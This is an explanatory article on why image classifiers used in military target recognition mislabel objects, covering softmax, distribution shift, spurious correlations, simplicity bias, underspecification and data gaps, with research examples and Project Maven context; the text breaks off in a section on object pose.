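# Machine-learning classification failures in target recognition: how training data gaps and spurious correlations produce wrong labels

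## How a trained classifier labels a target

Target recognition is the use of software to find and name objects of military interest in sensor data, such as a tank in drone video or a ship in a satellite photograph. Military writers often call it automatic target recognition, or ATR. Radar operators once did a version of this job by ear, identifying kinds of aircraft and vehicles by the sound of the returned signal. Most image recognition now relies on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of internal numbers called weights. Engineers set these weights using labelled example images instead of writing rules for the program.

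A trained classifier can score well in tests and still label a bus as a tank when the terrain or camera angle changes. These errors stem partly from how the network turns an image into a label and partly from how it was trained.

### From sensor to label

When a drone camera films a road from above, the software receives each frame as a grid of numbers, three for every pixel in a colour image (the amounts of red, green and blue). A radar image is also a grid, of signal strengths. The software has only these numbers to work with. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a study from the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the example of a trained algorithm that may correctly identify a cat but works on a long series of pixel values and has no concept of an animal.

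A detector then searches the frame and draws a rectangular box around each region that probably holds an object. Vehicles are seldom rectangular, so the box usually includes some of the surrounding road or sand. The detector crops the image to the box and passes it to a classifier, a program that gives an image one label from a fixed list. Many systems do both steps in a single network, but they are easier to follow when described separately.

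The classifier passes the pixel values through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers respond to small patterns such as edges and patches of texture, and later layers combine these into larger ones. The result is a list of features, often hundreds of numbers or more, which together record what patterns the box contains. The classifier learns these patterns during training, without an engineer choosing them. The last layer has a separate set of weights for each label, and it computes a label's score by multiplying every feature by its weight and adding up the products.

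The scores can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the score of label i, n is the number of labels and pᵢ is the resulting probability. Suppose a classifier has three labels and gives the box from the drone's frame a score of 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for bus.

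| Label | Score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4 | 54.6 | 84.4% |
| Truck | 2 | 7.4 | 11.4% |
| Bus | 1 | 2.7 | 4.2% |
| Total | | 64.7 | 100% |

The software reports the label with the highest probability, tank, with a confidence of 84.4%. Because softmax uses exponentials, a lead of two points over truck becomes a probability ratio of more than seven to one. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes the softmax output as the distribution of the label given the input and the training set so far. The 84.4% is therefore an estimate that depends on the particular images used in training. Whether boxes with that confidence hold tanks about 84 times in 100 is a separate property, called calibration.

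### Training and test data

The weights start as random numbers. In supervised training, people attach the correct label to every image in a collection, called the training data, and a training program then adjusts the weights to make the classifier's output match those labels as closely as possible. Labelling is slow work. According to a news item on *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a web page of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the agency planned to buy more than $700 million of data labelling, probably over several years.

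The usual measure of error for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If the box above does hold a tank, the error is −ln 0.844, or 0.17. If it holds a bus, the error is −ln 0.042, or 3.17, so a confident mistake costs a great deal more than a correct answer with some doubt left in it. Training lowers the average of this quantity over all N training images:

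average error = −(1/N) × [ln p(correct label, image 1) + … + ln p(correct label, image N)]

For each weight, the training program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the average error. It adjusts the weight slightly to lower that error, then repeats the whole procedure many thousands of times. The error formula does not account for why a label came out right. If one tank picture gets a high probability for "tank" because of the turret, and another gets the same probability because of the sand under the tracks, both contribute the same error.

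A low error on the training images is weak evidence by itself, since a large network can simply memorise them. Engineers therefore keep part of the collection out of training and measure accuracy on this test data. They normally split the collection at random. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the two sets are then samples from the same distribution, meaning that the same process produced the images and the same procedure selected them. A network that does well on the test set has learned something that holds across the whole collection, because one that had only memorised its training images would do badly.

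A test accuracy of 95% describes how well the classifier labels pictures from the same places and cameras as its training pictures. The test cannot check whether that accuracy holds elsewhere. The ICRC study points out that accuracy assessments often assume the training data correctly represent whatever the algorithm will encounter in use. It adds that in most civilian applications, training stops before deployment, so the weights stay the same when conditions change.

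### When use differs from training

Suppose the classifier has three labels, tank, truck and bus. Army photographers took most of its tank training pictures on desert ranges in summer, and most of its bus pictures come from towns. As a result, 95% of the tanks in the training pictures stand on sand and 95% of the buses stand on asphalt. An army then uses the classifier in a country with snowy winters and unpaved roads between villages.

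A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data in use. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), a paper on training methods, distinguishes two common forms. In a subpopulation shift, the proportions of the labels change, as when a classifier trained on equal numbers of buses and tanks is used on village roads that carry many buses and hardly any tanks. In a mechanism shift, objects with a given label look different from those in the training data, as tanks do under snow.

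A data gap is a kind of object, view, place or condition that occurs in use but is missing or rare in the training data. For example, the vehicle classifier's training data contains no snow, no ambulances and very few buses on sand.

The link between sand and the label "tank" is a spurious correlation: it holds in the collection but not reliably elsewhere. The turret, the tracks and the outline of the hull are core features, because they belong to the tank wherever it goes. The 2025 paper puts the difference in terms of probabilities. Split the image x into a core part x_c and a spurious part x_s, and write y for the label. Then

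P_train(x_c | y) = P_use(x_c | y), but P_train(x_s | y) ≠ P_use(x_s | y)

In words, tanks are as likely to have turrets in the new country as they were on the range, but less likely to stand on sand. Both lines compare training with use, so nobody can tell which features are spurious from the training data alone. They also need to know something about where the classifier will be used.

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation, such as "sand means tank, asphalt means bus". Excluding trucks, this rule correctly labels 95% of the collection and about 95% of a random test set without using the vehicle's shape. In the new country, where perhaps half the buses run on sandy roads, it labels those buses as tanks.

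Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with that layout but did no better than guessing when the researchers changed the positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) could each have separated the original pictures, and there may be other rules that fit. Testing on pictures with the same layout could not show which rule the network had learned. This is a toy example, and the researchers note that a convolutional network, the type most common in image recognition, could not use position as a shortcut in this way. But they cite the same pattern in real photographs, where classifiers that recognise cows on grassland fail to recognise cows at the beach.

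Data gaps and shortcuts often occur together, since a missing combination, such as buses on sand, makes a rule based on the ground look accurate. A gap can also cause errors without a shortcut. A classifier that relies entirely on hull shape may still fail on a tank seen from directly overhead if every training picture was taken from the side.

### A label for every object

Softmax divides 100% of the probability among the labels on the list, leaving none for objects that are not on it. If the detector draws a box around a combine harvester and the only labels are tank, truck and bus, the classifier will assign it one of those three.

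An object that matches "tank" strongly and one that matches every label poorly can get the same label at the same confidence, because softmax uses only the differences between scores. Suppose the harvester matches none of the labels well and scores −2 for tank, −4 for truck and −5 for bus. Softmax still gives tank 84.4%, because the differences between the scores are the same as before.

Microsoft's *FMV Grounding*, a current detection model for drone video and overhead imagery, uses a fixed list of labels, which engineers call a closed set. The list has six categories: person, vehicle, bike, aircraft, ship, and maritime objects. A user can type a prompt to limit the search to some of these categories but can't add new ones. An ambulance and a rocket launcher both count as "vehicle", so a correct label can still omit what a commander most needs to know.

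Each way of avoiding these wrong labels has limits. A detector may draw no box around an unfamiliar object, but then it misses the object. Engineers can add a label for "none of these", but the classifier has to learn that label from examples too, and no collection covers everything a camera might film. They can also discard labels below some confidence threshold, but the harvester's label, at 84.4% confidence, would pass most thresholds.

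### What target recognition does in 2026

The best-known American programme is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017. Drones were then producing video faster than analysts could watch it, according to *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank. Maven's core function was object detection, which means automatically finding and labelling objects in imagery and video. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the imagery side of the programme in January 2023. SpaceNews has described computer-vision models that learned from annotated datasets to identify vehicles, aircraft and military equipment in satellite photographs and drone feeds.

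Maven and Maven Smart System are different things, although press reports often use one name for both. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes Maven as the Pentagon programme whose work includes the target recognition models. Maven Smart System is a software platform, with Palantir as lead integrator, that combines detections from those models with many other sources; US Central Command's version drew on 179 of them in 2024. A possible target appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. From the same screen, the user can check the label, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach, and order a strike.

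The platform also contains large language models, which answer questions in ordinary language, search documents and help draft courses of action. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS said they can also take in thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns over time. When they do, any wrong labels from the vision models become part of their input. News coverage of "the AI in Maven" during 2026 has mostly concerned these language models. Anthropic's Claude filled the role until the company fell out with the Pentagon over limits on military use. In September, Emil Michael, a senior official, said the platform had moved to other suppliers "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's technology chief listed the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight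 models (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Replacing the language model does not correct errors in the vision models, such as confusing buses with tanks.

Pentagon officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said the platform had more than 100,000 users in September, up from about 50,000 in January. They also said it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. That figure covers everything the platform contributes to a strike and does not measure how often the labels were right.

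Much target recognition isn't directly connected to a strike. In 2025 Maxar, a satellite imagery company, announced an order from the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) for automated detection of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars at many sites at once, so that analysts can count them and notice changes. When the software is used with weapons, a person often decides whether to act on the label. The ICRC study cites a 2017 survey of 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 50 used automatic target recognition to advise an operator, who made the decision.

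### Accidental failure and deliberate deception

A classifier can also fail because of a deliberate attack. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), a catalogue with authors at Microsoft, distinguishes intentional from unintentional failures. In an intentional failure, an adversary tries to subvert the system, for example to have an object misclassified. In an unintentional failure, the system produces an unsafe result without any interference. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a document of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, lists distribution shift among the unintentional failures. The bus on the sandy road is an example, since a training set with too few such pictures is enough to cause the error.

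Szegedy and colleagues deliberately deceived a network into labelling a school bus an ostrich, though the case is often described as the same sort of mistake. They altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the change, and a well-known network then applied the label "ostrich" to every picture in the set they published. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) took the title of *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* from this result. They worry about war, where an enemy has every reason to cause such errors and where the law protects a school bus in normal use.

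One of the 2013 experiments suggests that errors like the ostrich rarely happen by chance. The researchers added random noise to images of handwritten digits until a person could barely read them, and the software still classified 51% correctly. It got none right when they deliberately altered the images, even though the damage was far less visible. The effects of bad weather and a dirty lens are closer to random noise than to these deliberate changes.

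The two kinds of failure can overlap. An enemy who learns that a classifier relies on sand to identify tanks can park tanks on grass. The deception is deliberate, but the weakness came from the training data and would have produced wrong labels even without an enemy.

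## How training picks up spurious correlations

### The tank legend

AI lecturers and textbook writers often tell the story of an army that trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network sorted the photographs correctly, including some that the researchers had held back from training, but then failed on a new set. Eventually someone noticed that the pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the pictures without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

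The tank story is probably untrue. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions of it in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no primary source for any of them. The earliest printed version in the collection, from 1992, is by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story without that word in a book he published the same year. Other versions differ on whether the tanks were American or Soviet, whether the sun shone on the tanks or on the empty woods, and whether the network relied on clouds, shadows or differences in how the film was developed.

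Branwen found two recollections from the 1960s that may be the source of the story. Laveen Kanal worked on a project at Philco-Ford that recognised tanks in aerial photographs, and recalled that it did well enough for the US Army to classify the final reports. The project's image processing also removed differences in overall brightness, which would have made the mistake in the story unlikely. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered hearing a talk about a network that detected tanks and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not say that anyone had checked. Branwen guesses that people repeated this suggestion until they began to treat it as a finding. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, nevertheless lists the story as an incident, with *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011) itself as a report on it.

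Branwen also thinks the story exaggerates the danger. Engineers now routinely standardise brightness, randomly alter training images, and start from networks already trained on large, varied collections, which all make such a crude mistake less likely. But similar mistakes have been documented. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

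### What ordinary training rewards

The standard way to train a classifier is to lower its average error on the training images, which is called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*). "Empirical" means that the average covers only the collected examples, not everything the classifier will meet in use. The error formula has no separate term for the background. A network trained this way will prioritise a spurious feature that correlates closely with the label and is relatively easy to learn, as *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains.

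A small example makes the trade visible. Suppose half the training pictures show tanks and half show buses, and the classifier has only two readings of each picture. The shape reading agrees with the label in 90% of pictures, since many of the vehicles are small or blurred. The background reading, sand or asphalt, agrees in 95%. For a given label, the two readings go wrong independently of each other. Let s be +1 for a tank shape and −1 for a bus shape, and let b be +1 for sand and −1 for asphalt. The classifier computes

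z = w_s × s + w_b × b

p(tank) = 1 / [1 + exp(−z)]

which is the softmax function for two labels, with z as the difference between their scores.

The average error is lowest when p(tank) equals the true share of tanks among pictures with the same two readings. A tank shape is nine times as common among tanks as among buses (0.9/0.1), and sand is 19 times as common (0.95/0.05). Because the readings err independently, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The best weights are therefore

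w_s = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20

w_b = ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

| Shape reading | Background | Share of pictures | p(tank) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | Sand | 43% | 99.4% | Tank |
| Tank | Asphalt | 7% | 32.1% | Bus |
| Bus | Sand | 7% | 67.9% | Tank |
| Bus | Asphalt | 43% | 0.6% | Bus |

When the background and the shape indicate different labels, the classifier always follows the background, and the shape only changes its confidence. This is the right policy for this collection, because the two conflict in 14% of the pictures and the background is correct in about 68% of those. It becomes a problem when the army uses the classifier somewhere else, where the background may not predict the label as well.

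| Where the classifier is used | Accuracy with both readings | Accuracy with shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| Places like those in training | 95% | 90% |
| Places where background and label are unrelated | 50% | 90% |
| Places where the background always misleads | 0% | 90% |

The optimiser worked correctly. No rule based on these two readings can score above 95% on the training pictures, and a rule that ignored the background would score five points lower. The mistake was to train the classifier to predict labels on desert ranges and town streets when the army needed it to work in other places.

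*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structural failure" for cases where the rule people want scores worse on the training distribution than the rule training finds. Its example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which might rest on information missing from the photograph.

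A neural network can learn to rely on a spurious feature when that feature predicts the training labels better than the real one does. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits, so a network using shape alone could be at most 75% accurate. They also coloured the digits red or green, and the colour matched the label for 90% of the digits in one half of the training data and 80% in the other. The network was 91.1% accurate in training but 23.7% accurate on test digits whose colour matched the label only 10% of the time. A network trained on grey digits was 73.0% accurate on the test.

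### When the core feature predicts perfectly

In the tank example, a more accurate shape reading, with 97% agreement, would have a weight of ln(0.97/0.03) = 3.48, enough to overrule the background every time. Real networks do not always follow this rule, and some rely on a shortcut even when the core feature is the better predictor.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built pictures with two halves. In one class, a handwritten 0 sat above a photograph of a car, and in the other, a handwritten 1 sat above a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label. A network trained on the vehicle photographs alone classified 95.4% correctly, but four standard networks trained on the combined pictures all reached 100% using only the digits. Replacing the vehicle half with one from a random picture had essentially no effect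 on their accuracy, while replacing the digit half in the same way reduced it to chance.

This tendency of training to settle on the simplest feature that works is called simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues used artificial data and measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. The simplest features need only one. Networks relied entirely on a one-piece feature even when the data contained 249 other, more complex features that each predicted the label perfectly. When they removed the simple feature, networks easily learned the complex ones and classified everything correctly.

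In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while every complex feature did so 100% of the time. The networks still used only the simple feature, and their test accuracy stayed at about 95%. A network could therefore rely on a background that predicts the label 95% of the time instead of a vehicle shape that always predicts it, if the shape is hard enough to learn.

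These data sets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers used images with features they had added themselves because the field had no general and rigorous definition of a feature. Morwani and colleagues supplied a definition and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much smaller than the networks in a drone.

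### How one feature starves another

The error formula is part of the explanation. When a picture's correct label has probability p, raising that label's score lowers the error at a rate of 1 − p, so the picture pulls on the weights less as p rises. Suppose the network learns about sand first and goes from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99 on most of its tank pictures. Those pictures now pull a fiftieth as hard as they did at the start, so the weights that would detect a turret hardly change, even though every picture contains a turret.

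*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect, with frequent features starving rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues gave it a more general definition. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1 in the training data, and z₂* the fully trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

so that making feature 1 stronger leaves the network less responsive to feature 2. They proved that this happens in a simplified network whenever two features differ in strength and the network learns them jointly.

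Their simplest experiment used points on a plane, arranged in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. When the crescents overlapped slightly from left to right, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. When the researchers moved the crescents just far enough apart for a nearly straight line to fit between them, the network separated the classes by horizontal position alone. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies for overfitting did not restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on large scores did. This supports the explanation, because the penalty keeps the influence of the training examples from fading.

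Pezeshki and colleagues compare the situation to a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so training gives it no further reason to learn chess, even though every page also contains information about how to play. They add that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature is also reliable in use, because ignoring weaker features protects the network from overfitting.

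### What newer theory changes

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) confirms that networks learn the shortcut first, but casts doubt on whether they always stop there. In the task it studies, the label depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, so neither input predicts the label alone, but together they predict it perfectly. A third input represents the background and agrees with the label most of the time.

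They proved that a small network learns the third input, the background, first and exponentially fast, which then suppresses learning of the true rule. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the background agrees with the label and 0% where it does not, even with about as much data as would teach the network the true rule if the background were absent. The proof applies to correlations so strong that exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. If exceptions remain a fixed share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule without forgetting the shortcut.

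This seems to conflict with the 95% experiment by Shah and colleagues, in which exceptions were fairly common and the networks kept relying on the spurious correlation. One possible reason is that their networks could memorise exceptions. They reached 98% to 99.9% accuracy on the training data but only about 95% on new data, so they had fitted many of the exceptions individually. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network cannot do this because it is trained on fresh examples at every step.

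Two other papers support the idea that early learning blocks later learning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a different simplified network and under a stated condition, that spurious features grow faster than core features early in training. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that picked up more complex features once the researchers prevented further training along the directions it had learned first. Whether this works in larger networks is an open question.

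Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask how much data a network needs before it leaves a shortcut. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. Each rule has a total cost in bits:

cost = L + N × D

L is the length of the rule itself, N is the number of training pictures, and D is the average number of extra bits needed to correct the rule's predictions for each picture. A background rule has a small L and a larger D. A shape rule has a large L and a small D, and becomes the cheaper of the two when

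N > (L_shape − L_background) / (D_background − D_shape)

Suppose shape predicts the label perfectly but takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the background does. If the background is right 95% of the time, using it needs 0.286 extra bits per picture, so shape gives the shorter total description after about 7,000 pictures. If the background is right 99% of the time, using it needs only 0.081 extra bits per picture, and the switch takes about 25,000 pictures. Removing exceptions to the background pattern from a collection therefore increases the number of pictures needed before shape becomes the better rule.

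Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits and found that networks moved from one feature to another in the predicted order. They also found that more data helps only up to a point, beyond which a network can move from shape to complicated cues about where a picture came from, such as which hospital took an X-ray. These cues lower the training error a little further but fail on pictures from new places.

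More data does not help in the earlier tank example, because the background predicts the label better than shape does at any sample size. An army that doubles its data by returning to the same ranges gets the same classifier. Geirhos and colleagues similarly argue that even very large data sets contain systematic biases and usually offer many shortcuts.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

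Sometimes the training data do not favour any one rule. If shape and background both predict the label perfectly, a classifier can use either, or any mixture, and get the same test score. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on test data from the training distribution. The classifier it produces then depends on arbitrary details, such as the random initial weights.

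Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. They then tested the copies on the standard test images, degraded versions of those images, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
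|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The 50 copies had nearly identical accuracy on the standard test, but their accuracy varied 24 times as much on pixelated images. A copy's standard test accuracy was a poor predictor of its accuracy on degraded images, so an engineer who used it to pick the best copy for bad conditions would be choosing almost at random. On average, two copies gave different labels to 16% of the standard images and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

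Underspecification explains why the copies differed, but not why they all did so badly. The average fell by 56 points on pixelated images, far more than the spread between copies, and on ObjectNet the spread was small. Most of the loss came from weaknesses the copies shared, which is consistent with training favouring certain features whatever the seed.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training, and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test. Two versions whose confidence was almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras differed clearly in calibration on the new one. An army that fits a new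 camera to its drones could face the same uncertainty, even after testing the classifier carefully on the old one.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

To study shortcuts in pictures closer to ordinary photographs, Sagawa and colleagues built a data set called Waterbirds. They took photographs from an existing collection of bird species and labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a background of either water (an ocean or lake) or forest.

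In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Each of the four combinations of label and background forms a group. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. In the test data, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough pictures to measure performance on the rare groups.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst:

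worst-group accuracy = the lowest value of [correct labels in group g / pictures in group g] over all groups g

The classifier in the tank example is 95% accurate on average, but its worst-group accuracy is 0% because it mislabels every tank on asphalt.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and got an average test accuracy of 97.3%, weighted by each group's share of the training data, but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) reports 97.3% and 63.2% for the same kind of training, and identifies the worst group as waterbirds on land. That group makes up only 1.2% of the training data, so misclassifying 40% of it lowers the weighted average by less than half a percentage point.

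The network had labelled every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it had fitted these exceptions without learning a rule that worked for new ones. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was already 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. The network therefore relied almost entirely on the background early in training, as the theory of simplicity bias predicts. With longer training it used some information about the bird, but not enough to label new exceptions reliably.

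The network had also started from weights trained on a large photograph collection. This is one of the safeguards on Branwen's list, but it did not prevent the shortcut. The experiment left out another safeguard on the list, which was to alter the training pictures at random.

The gap is even wider in a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. Sagawa and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, and Pezeshki and colleagues got nearly the same result, 94.6% and 40.4%. No one pasted these faces onto new backgrounds, so the effect is not limited to composite images.

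Worst-group accuracy can be measured only if someone knows which attribute matters and records it for every test picture. The score may also drop if the mix within a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes tests on a version of Waterbirds with a different mix of species in the smallest group. Most of the methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy, and one that had scored slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data fell by about 35%. Similarly, the pictures in a "tanks on asphalt" group may show only one model of tank, so a classifier that does well on them could do worse on other models.

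### When context is legitimate evidence

An object's surroundings can be useful evidence for a classifier, since tanks are more common on training ranges than in bus stations. People use context too. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings. However, removing the context affects people's answers much less than a network's.

The correct weight for the background depends on q, the share of cases in which the background agrees with the label where the classifier is used. In the tank example, this weight is ln[q/(1 − q)], which is 2.94 when q is 95%, 1.39 when q is 80%, and zero when q is 50%. The background should overrule a shape reading that is right 90% of the time only if q is above 90%. Below that, it can still adjust the confidence, but it should not decide the label. Ordinary training fixes the weight at the value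 for the training collection, and the classifier cannot detect that q has changed.

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test in which a spurious feature is harmful if it is enough to produce a label for an object that isn't in the picture. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that fails this test, describing an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. The tank classifier also fails. If the detector draws a box around bare sand and the shape reading is zero, the background alone gives "tank" a probability of 95%.

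That test doesn't cover cases where the object is in plain view but the background still leads to the wrong label. Lynch and colleagues measured this using computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds. In the easiest version, 97% of each breed's pictures in one half of the training data, and 87% in the other half, had a background unique to that breed. In the test pictures, every breed appeared on a background that had belonged to another. A classifier that used only the background would get all of them wrong. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, got 72% right after ordinary training. In the hardest version, where pairs of breeds shared pairs of backgrounds and the test swapped them, it got 47% right. The network had learned a good deal about dogs, but the background still changed many of its answers.

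## What is missing from the training data

When a classifier is given a kind of picture missing from its training data, such as a tank seen from above or an ambulance in snow, it labels the picture using weights learned from other kinds of pictures.

### How a classifier labels something it has never seen

Suppose photographers took every picture in the tank, truck and bus collection from the side. The classifier has learned three features, and its last layer gives them these weights:

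| Feature | Weight for tank | Weight for truck | Weight for bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Row of windows | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Long plain rectangle | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A tank seen from the side shows its tracks but neither of the other features. It scores 3 for tank and 0 for the other two labels, and softmax gives tank 91%. From directly overhead, the hull hides the tracks and the tank looks like a long rectangle. It now scores 0 for tank, 2 for bus and 1 for the third label, so the classifier labels it a bus with 67% confidence and gives tank 9%.

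No tank in the training pictures looked like a plain rectangle, so training did not raise the weight linking that feature to the label "tank". The weights for that feature came from the trucks and buses, whose sides happened to be long and flat. If the collection had contained short buses and long trucks, the model would probably have labeled the same tank a truck. The nearest training examples are therefore the ones that share the most features with the new picture, even though a person might see no resemblance.

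In a test reported in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), image networks labelled a rotated stretcher as a matchstick. The researchers suspect that its legs looked like matches. Confidence scores do not reliably reveal such errors. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that a classifier relying on texture, colour or background can be confident about unfamiliar images that share those cues with a class it knows.

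A gap in the training data can also make a model rely more on an existing shortcut. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures to descriptions, on objects with altered viewpoints and sizes. Accuracy fell steeply, and a larger share of the errors came from the background. This may be because the background was the only part of the picture that still looked familiar.

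### Camera angle and sensor

The best-known military example is a US Air Force test from 2021. Defense One described it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, using remarks by Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official. An experimental target recognition program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from nearly overhead.

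The program had performed well in ideal conditions. After the change, Simpson said, it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", yet its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%. He blamed the people who had supplied the wrong training data, and he did not think the Air Force should give up on the technology.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result cannot show which of them caused the failure. The angle alone could have a large effect, because a missile raised for launch looks like a tall cylinder from an oblique angle and more like a disc from overhead.

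All of this comes from one spoken account by General Simpson. The Air Force published no design for the test, so outsiders do not know how many images it used, whether the 25% accounts for missed missiles as well as wrong labels, or how the program arrived at 90%. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", although Simpson was describing a test. His account is plausible, since D'Amour and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they moved their eye-disease classifier to an unfamiliar camera, but it is an anecdote, and its numbers are weak evidence.

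The Defense One article also cites Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, who attributes such failures to training data with too much from one sensor or vantage point and too little from other angles, distances and conditions. Armed forces often have this problem because they hold a lot of overhead imagery and very little of any other type.

### Object pose

Turning an object changes its picture much as moving the camera does, and researchers can measure the effect with computer graphics. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Inception-v3, a Google image classifier, on pictures generated from detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus, a taxi and a traffic light. The classifier was 77% accurate on ordinary photographs, and it labelled 83% of the generated pictures correctly when the objects appeared in common positions.

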